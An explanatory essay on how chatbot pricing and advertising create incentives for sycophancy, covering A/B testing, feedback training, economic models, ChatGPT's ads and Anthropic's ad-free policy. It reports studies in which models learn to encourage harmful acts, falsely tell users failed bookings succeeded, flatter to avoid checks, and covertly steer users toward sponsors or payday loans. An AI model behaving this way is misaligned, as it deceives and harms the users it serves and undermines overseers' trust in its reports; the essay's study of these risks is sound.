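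Counting everyone equally makes more sense for a company that wants to grow. OpenAI had reasons to want growth regardless of how it charged users. It needed billions of dollars from investors, who had valued it at $500 billion by late 2025, and it had signed commitments of up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips. It was also losing ground to Google and Anthropic. In his memo, Altman said better use of user signals should help achieve goals such as reaching the top of the LM Arena ranking, which brings in no revenue directly.

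These motives are hard to separate, because investors value users partly for the revenue they may bring later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with subscribers leaving. The GPT-4o case shows that a metric based on how often users return can favour a flattering model, but not that subscriptions or any other source of revenue made OpenAI choose that metric.

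### How much can an A/B test select for?

If a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, its chatbot should gradually acquire whatever habits bring people back. Some of those habits, such as giving correct answers, help users. But the chatbot might also learn to avoid unwelcome corrections, end a finished answer with a tempting question, or hide its uncertainty so that the user doesn't try a rival. These habits keep users without helping them, and they may often become more common than the helpful ones because it is harder to make a model more helpful.

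The strength of this effect depends on how strongly flattery correlates with return visits. Suppose the correlation across candidate versions of a model is 0.3, and that both flattery and the measured return rate follow a bell curve. Of five candidates, the one with the highest return rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for return rate and 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35, standard deviations above the mean for flattery. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Five such selections in a row, each among new variations on the previously chosen version, would raise flattery by about 1.7 standard deviations. If flattery drove users away, the correlation would be negative and the same procedure would make the chatbot blunter.

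The main objection is that each test provides very little information. A decision to release an update or drop it provides at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a choice among five versions provides at most about 2.3 bits. That is far too little to teach a model an elaborate strategy for keeping people attached, so the choice can only favour a tendency that the candidates already have to different degrees. A company gets far more information for shaping behaviour by training on millions of comparisons a day.

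This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests alone created much of today's sycophancy, but it's less reassuring when a company also trains on users' feedback. With HH, that training probably produced the extra flattery. A single bit of information from the A/B test was then enough to help the flattering version get approved despite some experts' doubts.

Companies can also get around the small number of live tests by predicting their results. Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's answers, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Its scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those versions received in live tests. A company with such an accurate predictor can screen many versions before showing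 any to users. However, the researchers warn that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict.

### Training on users' approval

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about training on users' feedback. In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved of answers that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

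The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background descriptions, and gave them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After this training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy.

Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

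Because language models played the users, these experiments show what can happen if some people reward harmful answers, but do not measure how many people do. A great many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a day or two, whereas the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found would be much harder to notice. A company that judges its chatbot by an average can reward such behaviour without detecting it. If encouragement made 2% of users 10 percentage points more likely to return each day, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 points, and the company would see only a slightly more popular chatbot.

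Later work suggests that the side effects of such training vary by model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, then trained them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model, although it was instructed to stay truthful. For the other model, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became more popular. Across the study, harmful behaviour increased after training in about nine out of ten comparisons, but some of the increases were small.

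Meta's experiment is more informative about chatbots because it involved real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the company's assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. With the heaviest weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live A/B test, which was about three more per 10,000 answers because hearts are rare. The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers did not test whether the chatbot agreed with users more, or whether users of the heart-trained versions stayed longer.

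People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had only just said hello. Both versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A company that charges by the message would have good reason to reject such a model, while one that charges a flat monthly fee might not mind, because shorter conversations reduce its computing costs.

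## What does each way of charging reward on paper?

Whether a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges and on what each answer costs. In a simple model, let m be the number of messages a user sends in a month, c the inference cost of each answer, and r the share of users who stay from one month to the next. If r is the same every month, the average user stays for 1/(1 − r) months, so 90% retention means an average stay of ten months. A user's lifetime value is the monthly profit multiplied by the length of the stay. This is what the company earns from that user before fixed costs such as training new models.

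- With advertising, it is (a − c)m/(1 − r), where a is the advertising revenue per message.
- With a subscription, it is (P − cm)/(1 − r), where P is the monthly price.
- With usage charges, it is (k − c)m/(1 − r), where k is the price per message.

Any company wants profitable users to stay, because r has the same effect in every formula. The effect of m differs, because an extra message brings in money under advertising or usage charges but only adds to costs under a subscription.

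### What flattery is worth in an invented example

Suppose a user sends 300 messages a month, each answer costs 2 cents, and 90% of users stay each month. Ads bring in 3 cents a message, the subscription costs $20 a month, and the usage price is 5 cents a message. These numbers are invented, so the gaps between the three starting values mean little, and the changes from those values are more informative.

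| What happens | Advertising | Subscription | Usage charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $140 | $90 |
| 10% more messages | $33 (+10%) | $134 (−4%) | $99 (+10%) |
| Retention rises to 91% | $33 (+11%) | $156 (+11%) | $100 (+11%) |
| 10% more messages, and retention rises to 91% | $37 (+22%) | $149 (+6%) | $110 (+22%) |
| 10% more messages, but retention falls to 89% | $30 (no change) | $122 (−13%) | $90 (no change) |

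If flattery only makes people chat more, the subscription company's monthly profit per user falls from $14 to $13.40. To make up the difference, the average user would have to stay nearly two weeks longer, which requires retention to rise by about 0.43 percentage points. A trial would need about 75,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small within a month.

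The last row makes the weakest case for advertising and usage charges as safeguards against flattery. In this row, flattery annoys enough people that one more user in a hundred leaves each month, while the rest chat more. The subscription company loses 13%, but a company that relies on ads or usage charges breaks even and has no financial reason to fix the problem.

Comparing percentage gains can mislead, though. When flattery raises both use and retention, the subscription company gains only 6%, but that is about $9 per user, compared with $7 for the advertising company and $20 for the one that charges by use. Flattery is still profitable under subscriptions, but only when it keeps people paying, whereas advertising and usage charges also reward it for keeping people talking.

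### Heavy users and cheap answers

Averages hide the users whose dependence is most worrying. At 2 cents an answer, a $20 subscriber who sends more than 1,000 messages a month costs more than they pay. Someone who sends 1,500 loses the company $10 a month, and flattery that makes this person stay longer adds to the loss. Under advertising or usage charges, the same person is five times as valuable as the average user. A flat fee therefore gives a company some reason not to encourage all-night conversations. But it doesn't protect a user who can't do without a short chat every evening, because that user is close to the ideal subscriber.

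Companies can limit usage to avoid losing money on heavy users. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI pricing, notes that some customers use orders of magnitude more than others, and that charging everyone the same price creates pressure to limit consumption. Once a plan has a message limit, more usage can again bring in more revenue, because a user who keeps reaching the limit may move to a more expensive plan.

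*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that subscriptions can also reward a company for giving lower-quality answers to cut costs. Flattery could help to hide the drop in quality, since agreeing with a user takes no more computing than disagreeing, and someone who feels understood may not notice that the reasoning has got worse.

Falling inference costs would weaken the subscription company's reason to discourage long conversations. If an answer cost 0.2 cents instead of 2, a 10% rise in messages would pay for itself if it raised retention by only 0.03 percentage points. The company would then be close to the position of a social network, for which extra use costs little.

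### When ads do not cover the cost

The advertising formula gives a negative value when a is smaller than c. If ads bring in only 1 cent a message, the user in the example has a lifetime value of minus $30, and flattery that raises both use and retention increases the loss to $37. A company in this position would want free users to send fewer messages, unless it expected to earn from them later.

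OpenAI may well be in this position with many of its free users. Its advertising revenue is less than $2 a year per weekly user, or at most 17 cents a month. At the invented cost of 2 cents an answer, that would pay for at most eight answers a month. The true cost is not public, and it varies greatly between a quick reply and a long piece of reasoning.

Even when ads cover the average cost of a message, they may not cover the cost of the messages that flattery adds. Suppose flattery adds 10% more messages, all in personal conversations where no advertiser wants to appear, such as one about a quarrel with the user's mother. Revenue stays at $9 a month and costs rise from $6 to $6.60, so profit falls by a fifth. Flattery could still be profitable in conversations that attract advertisers, such as one about a planned kitchen renovation.

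### When free users later subscribe

A free user who costs more than they bring in can still be worth serving because they might subscribe later. Let r now be the share of free users who remain on the free plan each month, u the share who upgrade, and S the lifetime value of a subscriber. A free user is worth ((a − c)m + uS)/(1 − r). If S is $140 and there are no ads, serving free users pays off only if more than 4.3% upgrade each month. If ads bring in 1 cent a message, that threshold falls to 2.1%.

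Extra upgrades can be worth more than extra messages. In the original example, with ads at 3 cents, one more upgrade per hundred free users a month adds $14 to the value of each free user, while 10% more messages add $3. A company that sells both ads and subscriptions therefore has good reason to judge its free chatbot by how many users it gets to subscribe.

Flattery could raise or lower the number of people who upgrade. Someone who has grown attached to the chatbot may pay rather than wait for the daily limit to reset. But if the free chatbot already makes people feel clever, they may have little reason to want a better model.

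Adding a plan with ads can also lead subscribers to stop paying. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 people. When they added one full-featured plan with ads to a choice between a limited free plan and a premium subscription, free users tended to move up to it and paying subscribers to move down to it. Adding a second plan with ads helped keep subscribers on the premium plan while still attracting free users. The experiments measured stated intentions, and people may behave differently when they actually have to pay. In the invented example, a subscriber who moves down to a free plan with ads costs the company $110.

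### When users notice the bill or the flattery

Charging by usage discourages extra messages in a way that advertising doesn't, because the user pays for each one. In the example, 10% more messages raise the monthly bill from $15 to $16.50. If the higher bill makes one more customer in a hundred leave each month, the company gains nothing. If customers stick to a budget of $15, flattery can raise revenue only by making them remain customers for longer.

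Charging by the token discourages unnecessary output only if customers can tell what they are paying for. According to *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), services that charge this way can bill for internal reasoning that the user never sees and for drafts that an application generates but doesn't deliver. Customers may have no way of knowing whether a higher bill came from harder questions or from needlessly long answers.

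A company can also gain less from flattery if users notice it. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) analyses an emotional-support chatbot whose only reward is engagement. The chatbot has information that the user lacks about whether the user needs support. The user keeps talking only if the chance of needing support seems high enough.

Suppose 30% of users need support, and users keep talking only if they are at least 50% sure they need it. An honest chatbot would keep 30% of all users talking. The most profitable chatbot tells everyone who needs support, and about 43% of those who don't, that they need it. It keeps 60% of all users talking, half of them needlessly. If users want to be 75% sure, the chatbot can mislead only about 14% of those who don't need support before users stop believing it, and it keeps 40% talking. Pahuja and colleagues also find that the chatbot has to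 lie less often to users who have some sense of their own emotional state.

This chatbot manipulates people by telling them they are worse off than they are, which isn't flattery. But the same logic should apply to praise, since a compliment is worth less to the company when the user doubts it. The result also depends on users knowing how often the chatbot misleads people in general. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people often thought the flattering chatbot was objective, so users' doubt may not limit flattery much in practice.

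### Plans with ads and plans without them

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) focuses on how a company can offer a cheaper plan without losing premium customers. It does not model sycophancy, but works out what happens to users when the company can change its quality, advertising and prices together.

They assume a single company with no rivals. Each of its plans has a level of quality, an amount of advertising and a price. Higher quality means a more capable model, more computing per answer or a larger allowance, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Users differ in how much they value quality, but the company can't tell who values it most, so it has to let them choose a plan. Ads make a plan less useful because sponsorship may bias the advice and people may withhold private details. Ads also earn more on a better service, since a more capable chatbot can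 match them to users more accurately.

Without advertising, the company offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could sell them a cheap plan, but some premium customers would then switch to it, and the company would have to cut its premium price to keep the rest. Ad revenue can make the cheap plan worthwhile despite these losses.

In one of the paper's examples, a full load of ads makes a plan 60% less useful. Under the formulas, the quarter of users who value quality least still get nothing useful. The next 42% get a plan with full advertising and are better off than they would be without advertising in the market. The next 18% see some ads and the top 15% see none, and both groups are worse off. The ad-free subscribers get the same service as before but pay more, because the cheaper plans they might otherwise choose have become less attractive.

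A limit on advertising can therefore help even people who never see an ad. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the maximum ad load removes 90% of a plan's usefulness, and they compare consumer surplus, the value users get above what they pay, under different limits. This surplus is 0.032 with unrestricted advertising, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with ads capped at 78% of the maximum. The units are arbitrary, but consumer surplus is 55% higher with the cap than with unrestricted advertising and 18% higher than with a ban.

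The cap helps because it makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the company has to offer premium customers a better deal to stop them from switching to them. A much tighter cap removes the revenue that made it worthwhile to serve people who value quality least, so the company makes their plans worse. As the cap tightens, consumer surplus falls for a while, then rises again as the cap approaches a ban, because by then there is little ad-funded service left to lose.

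This result does not always hold. In the earlier example, where a quarter of users get nothing useful, even a slight cap reduces consumer surplus, because it takes useful service away from people who were only just worth serving. Whether a moderate cap would help ChatGPT's users depends on how much its ads damage the service and how much ad revenue rises when answers improve, and Ji and colleagues do not estimate either. Competition could also change the result, since a company with rivals can't freely raise the price of its ad-free plan.

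In this model, quality means whatever users value, which may include flattery. If so, flattery benefits the company because it can make a plan more attractive without using more computing power. A cap on ads would not change that, but it could reduce the reward for prolonging conversations. In the invented example, if a 78% cap cut ad revenue in proportion, from 3 cents a message to 2.3, the profit per message would drop from 1 cent to about a third of a cent. Ten per cent more messages would then be worth $1 per user instead of $3.

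### When to show an ad

In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) examine when a company should show an ad to a free user. They do not consider changes in quality, and they do not model sycophancy either.

Each time the user asks something, the company chooses whether to include an ad in the answer, which costs the same to produce either way. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Ad-free answers build up good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay, and once there is enough of it the user subscribes. Answers with ads build up ad exposure, which makes the user more likely to leave. Ad exposure also lowers how much good experience the user needs before subscribing, on the reasoning that some people will pay to escape ads.

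The best policy is to show an ad only when it earns more now than it costs in later retention and subscriptions. Ads should go to the users who mind them least and to the questions that advertisers pay most for. The choice matters most for someone on the verge of subscribing. Suppose one more month without ads would persuade a user to pay. With the invented numbers above, showing ads that month would bring in $9 but delay the subscription, costing the company $14 in subscription profit and $6 for another month of free service, so the company does better to leave the ads out. Zhang and colleagues find that a higher cost of serving free users favours ad-free answers for people close to subscribing, because delaying their subscriptions means paying for more free service.

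In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads every time brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscriptions. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers, at a high short-term cost. The best policy fell between these extremes, and a company that began with heavy advertising could not fully recover by dropping it later. The damage from ads depends on how strongly people react to them, which the researchers had to assume. Facebook's users have reacted only weakly to changes in how many ads they see.

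Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger rivals push a company towards ad-free answers. Part of this follows from the model, in which ads earn less when users have a better alternative because fewer of them read each answer. The rest depends on the assumption that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers does not shrink as rivals improve. It could easily shrink, because a company that expects to lose its free users next year has less reason to invest in their goodwill and might show them as many ads as it can before they go. In the main version of the model, subscribers also never leave, which makes them an unusually safe investment.

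In this model, flattery would most naturally count as part of the good experience that leads people to subscribe. A company would then have reason to flatter free users even if it showed them no ads, especially those who were nearly ready to pay. Choosing subscriptions over advertising would change the purpose of the flattery without necessarily reducing it.

### Flattery as a way to avoid checks

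Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, do model sycophancy, and in their model agreement earns the company nothing. (Xiaoyu Cheng is an economist, and a different person from the Cheng who led the experiments on personal conflicts.)

A company advertises how reliable its model is, perhaps on graduate-level mathematics. A user who asks about her taxes doesn't know whether the model is as reliable there, and the company wants her to think it is. The company decides in advance how a model that is less reliable on taxes should turn its best estimate into an answer. She knows this rule, but not whether it applies to the model she is using. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to what she already believed than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

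If a user checks every answer equally often, a company that wants its weak model to seem reliable does better to make it exaggerate than to make it agree with her. A reliable model has good evidence, so its answers often differ greatly from what she expected. A weak model has to rely more on her existing belief, so its honest answers stay close to that belief. Answers far from what she expected are therefore a sign of reliability.

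Suppose she expects a repair to cost $1,000 and the weak model's best estimate is $1,100. At the reliability levels in Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the company would have the model give a figure of about $1,180 if she never checked its answers, $1,119 if she checked a quarter of them, and $1,106 if she checked them all. More checking reduces the exaggeration, but $6 of it remains even when she checks every answer.

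The result changes if the user accepts answers that fit her expectations and checks the ones that surprise her. A check tends to count against a weak model even when it has answered honestly, because its answers are usually further from the truth than a reliable model's. The company can avoid some of these checks by moving answers towards what she already believes. In one example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an entirely expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best policy is then to make about 85% of answers sycophantic and exaggerate the rest.

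In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, sycophancy becomes more common as the company advertises higher reliability, because each check then does more damage to a model that falls short. It becomes less common when the model is almost as reliable as advertised, or when it has so little knowledge of the topic that it has to sound bold to seem reliable at all. Sycophancy should therefore vary by subject. They cite a benchmark in which models accepted a self-described expert's wrong claim more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. That result fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models are more confident in their arithmetic.

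The theory depends heavily on how people check answers. If the user only wants an accurate estimate, checking surprising answers more often is a mistake in this model, since those answers are more likely to come from a reliable source. Checking them more often makes sense when mistakes have worse consequences after a departure from the status quo, as for an employee whose boss forgives errors in the usual procedure but not in a new one. The user also has to know the company's rule for distorting answers, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary user. The model covers only estimates that someone can check, which leaves out most praise and nearly all validation of people's conduct.

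Still, Cheng and Reshidi identify a reason to flatter that would remain even if a company stopped training on thumbs-up ratings. However it charges, the company wants to keep users from deciding that its model is unreliable and leaving. This incentive is stronger when the company loses more money from each departure. In the invented example, preventing one departure per hundred users each month is worth about $3 per user to the advertising company, $10 to the usage-based company, and $16 to the subscription company.

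## Does advertising make a chatbot more flattering?

Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot, and flattery might help, but there is no direct evidence that ads have made any chatbot more flattering. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of sycophancy in the ad-supported and ad-free versions of the same chatbot. Researchers have tested how readily models promote a sponsor's products, which is a different problem from flattery.

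### More ads or more persuasive ones

A company that sells ads can earn more by showing more of them or by making more money from each one. Showing more ads means keeping users talking, and flattery may help with that. Trying to make more from each ad tempts the company to steer users towards sponsors, and flattery can make that harder.

A sponsor gains when a chatbot agrees with users who want the sponsor's product and disagrees with users who don't. Suppose a user is about to buy a $200 coffee machine, and a sponsor sells one for $400. A chatbot that steers users toward the sponsor's product would find fault with her choice. But if she already wanted the $400 machine and couldn't really afford it, telling her that she deserved it would please both her and the sponsor.

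A short conversation with someone who is ready to buy can also earn more from ads than a long one, because someone comparing coffee machines may click on an ad after only three answers.

### ChatGPT's ads so far

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and published principles for them. It promised that ads would not influence answers, and that it would label ads, keep them separate from answers and always offer a way to avoid them. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

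OpenAI's promise about answers rules out steering, and its promise about time spent addresses the pressure to prolong conversations, but neither mentions flattery. Time spent is only one measure of engagement, so OpenAI could keep both promises and still train ChatGPT to bring people back more often. It had set a target for daily users only a few months earlier.

The test began on 9 February for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. In the February announcement, OpenAI repeats the promise about answers. The passage on long-term value discusses how relevant ads can be and doesn't mention time spent, but OpenAI also says the test puts the January principles into practice,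 so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

OpenAI at first required ChatGPT advertisers to commit at least $200,000. Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* describes OpenAI's plans to drop that minimum in April and begin charging per click. The self-service system opened on 5 May. By the end of August, OpenAI was selling ads in much of the world, and sales before the holiday season were running at about $2 billion a year.

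Most answers still carry no ad. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, and in only 6.7% of responses about games. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads in 26% of answers to prompts with a commercial purpose, and never more than one ad per answer. Both studies come from companies that sell marketing services, and neither sample represents what people ordinarily ask.

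OpenAI has already loosened some of its rules on ads in ChatGPT. In January it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads, and had changed its rules four times since March. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because someone shopping for vitamins, for example, isn't necessarily having a sensitive conversation.

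### What a view rewards and what a click rewards

Advertisers can now pay OpenAI per view or per click. They can also ask it to aim their ads at people likely to buy, usually while still paying per click. OpenAI earns the same from a pay-per-view ad whether or not the user cares about it, but earns nothing from a pay-per-click ad that the user ignores.

Two invented conversations show the difference. The $3 price per click is at the low end of the bids that OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends to new advertisers, and the other numbers are made up.

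| | Long talk about a quarrel | Short search for running shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 40 | 4 |
| Ads shown | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of a click on each ad | 0.1% | 5% |
| Revenue at 3 cents a view | 15 cents | 6 cents |
| Revenue at $3 a click | 1.5 cents | 30 cents |
| Cost at 2 cents an answer | 80 cents | 8 cents |

The conversation about the quarrel brings in more money than the one about shoes if advertisers pay per view, and far less if they pay per click. It loses money either way, so a company with these costs would not want to prolong it. If each answer cost only 0.2 cents, the conversation would make a profit of 7 cents when advertisers pay per view, but still lose 6.5 cents when they pay per click. Flattery that keeps people talking is therefore most likely to be profitable when answers are cheap and advertisers pay per view.

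OpenAI's auction also favours people who are shopping for something specific. The winner depends on both the advertiser's bid and the ad's relevance, and the price depends on the runner-up. In the standard version of such an auction, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, so a shoe shop that bids $3 with a score of 0.8 (a total of 2.4) beats a bank that bids $5 with a score of 0.3 (a total of 1.5). The shop pays $1.88, the lowest bid that would have matched the bank's total. Personal conversations often lack a relevant advertiser. SE Ranking found that more than half of the ads on relationship prompts were unrelated to the topic.

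Payment per click still leaves some reason to prolong a conversation. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the ad system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns. Past chats can also influence later ads. A user who feels understood may mention a bad back or a plan to move house, and OpenAI's system could use that to choose a more relevant ad the next week, even though the advertiser never sees the conversation. Flattery could therefore raise click revenue even if the flattering conversation contained no ad, but nobody has measured whether it does.

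It isn't clear how long advertisers will keep paying current prices. In *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), advertisers reported paying between $3 and $22 a click. But shops earn an average of 89 cents from a visit through a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 through a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). A click would have to cost about 26 cents to match Google's rate of return, but one advertiser whose figures Rijo obtained paid $1.72.

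If the price per click falls towards 26 cents, OpenAI will need many more clicks to earn the same amount. Longer conversations would provide some, but better-matched ads would probably provide more, and the quickest way to make ads more persuasive would be to put them in the answers. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to judge their spending by sales and serious enquiries, because cheap clicks can mislead. Advertisers who follow this advice also have little to gain from users who merely enjoy chatting.

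### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the ChatGPT ads began and explained why in a *New York Times* essay two days later. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports her view that the company risks repeating Facebook's mistakes.

Hitzig worries about ads based on what people have confided to ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her warning that such ads could manipulate users. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. But she feared that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business gives a company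 strong reasons to override its own rules. Facebook's early promises to its users also weakened over time.

Most of this argument is about steering, but Hitzig also discussed flattery. She pointed to reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering, and took this as a sign that its principles were eroding. But this is also evidence against blaming advertising for sycophancy, because OpenAI was pursuing engagement and released the sycophantic GPT-4o update when it had no ads.

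The reply is correct about the past, but ads could still make the pressure worse, because a free user's daily visit used to cost OpenAI money and now brings some in. The extra incentive is currently small. If daily use rose by 5% and ad revenue rose in proportion, OpenAI would gain about $100 million a year, or 0.2% of its annualized revenue. But Hitzig's argument is about what happens as advertising grows. The looser rules on health and finance ads are the kind of change she predicted, although OpenAI has not loosened its promise about answers.

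### Why OpenAI wants ads and Anthropic doesn't

OpenAI argues that ads let more people use a good chatbot. The Free and Go plans take a lot of computing to run, and OpenAI says ads fund higher limits and better models for people who can't or won't pay more. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a consumer panel in which most people would tolerate ads in exchange for free access, though they worried about ads that are hard to tell apart from the chatbot's advice.

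OpenAI also has a strong commercial interest in this position, since most of its users pay nothing and it has a share sale ahead. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that two years before, Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort". Hitzig accepted that free access matters, and in her essay she proposed other ways to fund it.

In March OpenAI reported, without publishing figures, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. Even if trust did hold steady, that would be weak evidence about flattery, because people in the experiments on personal conflicts trusted the flattering chatbot more. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users also can't check whether advertisers have influenced an answer, since they see neither the training data nor the training process.

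Anthropic took the opposite position on 4 February, five days before ChatGPT's ads began. *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will carry no ads, and describes two separate dangers. The first is that advertising could steer answers towards sales. If a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertisers would also have to consider whether it could sell something. The second is that even ads kept entirely apart from the answers would reward a company for the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic adds that nobody yet understands well how a model turns the goals it is given into behaviour, so advertising goals could have unpredictable effects.

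Anthropic's point about separate ads is a good one, because OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers does not address it. But the point is about incentives, and Anthropic offers no evidence that ads have made a chatbot worse. Anthropic's subscriptions and usage charges also reward it when people keep coming back, so it faces some of the same pressure.

Anthropic gives up little revenue by not running ads. Businesses supply most of its revenue, and far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. Even if Claude had 100 million weekly users and earned $2 a year from ads for each of them, roughly what ChatGPT earns, ads would bring in $200 million, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. The company has also used its ad-free policy to attract customers, with a Super Bowl campaign that mocked ads in AI. It has not ruled out changing the policy, and has promised only to be open about its reasons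 if it does.

### When a company asks a model to favour sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of steering. The researchers had 23 models from seven families act as flight-booking assistants, with hidden instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines because the company earned a commission on those tickets. The models didn't have to follow this suggestion and could still put the customer first. The sponsored airlines were picked at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline wouldn't affect the result.

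In the first experiment, each of 23 models had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

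The second experiment is the most relevant to flattery. A customer asked to book a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a more expensive sponsored flight 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have gone along with the customer's choice. Grok then nearly always described the sponsored flight more positively than the one the customer had chosen, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever did. The models rarely hid the higher price, but on average they hid the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus hid it almost every time.

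Wu and colleagues also told ten models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and had a customer in serious financial trouble ask them for advice. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the loans more than 60% of the time.

These results show that many models will work against a user's interests when a company gently asks them to. They do not show whether such requests make models more or less sycophantic, because the researchers did not measure praise of the user or agreement with mistaken beliefs. The results also don't describe ChatGPT if it runs as OpenAI says, without instructions from sponsors behind its answers. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

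Instructing a chatbot to protect the user does not always stop it from favoring sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both recommended sponsored flights more often than without the instruction in most conditions, and often more than 90% of the time. Most other models at least partly followed such instructions.

Users may be able to protect themselves from sponsored recommendations more easily. A follow-up study, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that a user request of about thirty tokens defeated these recommendations in twelve models. A table that puts the two prices side by side makes the cheaper flight hard to miss. Flattery is harder to defeat this way, because someone who asks whether they treated a sister fairly has no prices to compare.

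Without such a comparison, people may not object to steering. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people rated a chatbot's answers more highly when the answers contained unlabelled ads, but found the practice manipulative and less trustworthy once they knew about it. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings alone might therefore get no warning that the chatbot had begun to promote products covertly. The experiment tested ads woven into the answer, whereas ChatGPT's ads are labelled and appear below it. The experiment also did not test whether ads make a chatbot agree with its users more.

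### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran the first large audit of ChatGPT's real ads. They created 91 accounts that imitated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, roughly one for every 35 conversations.

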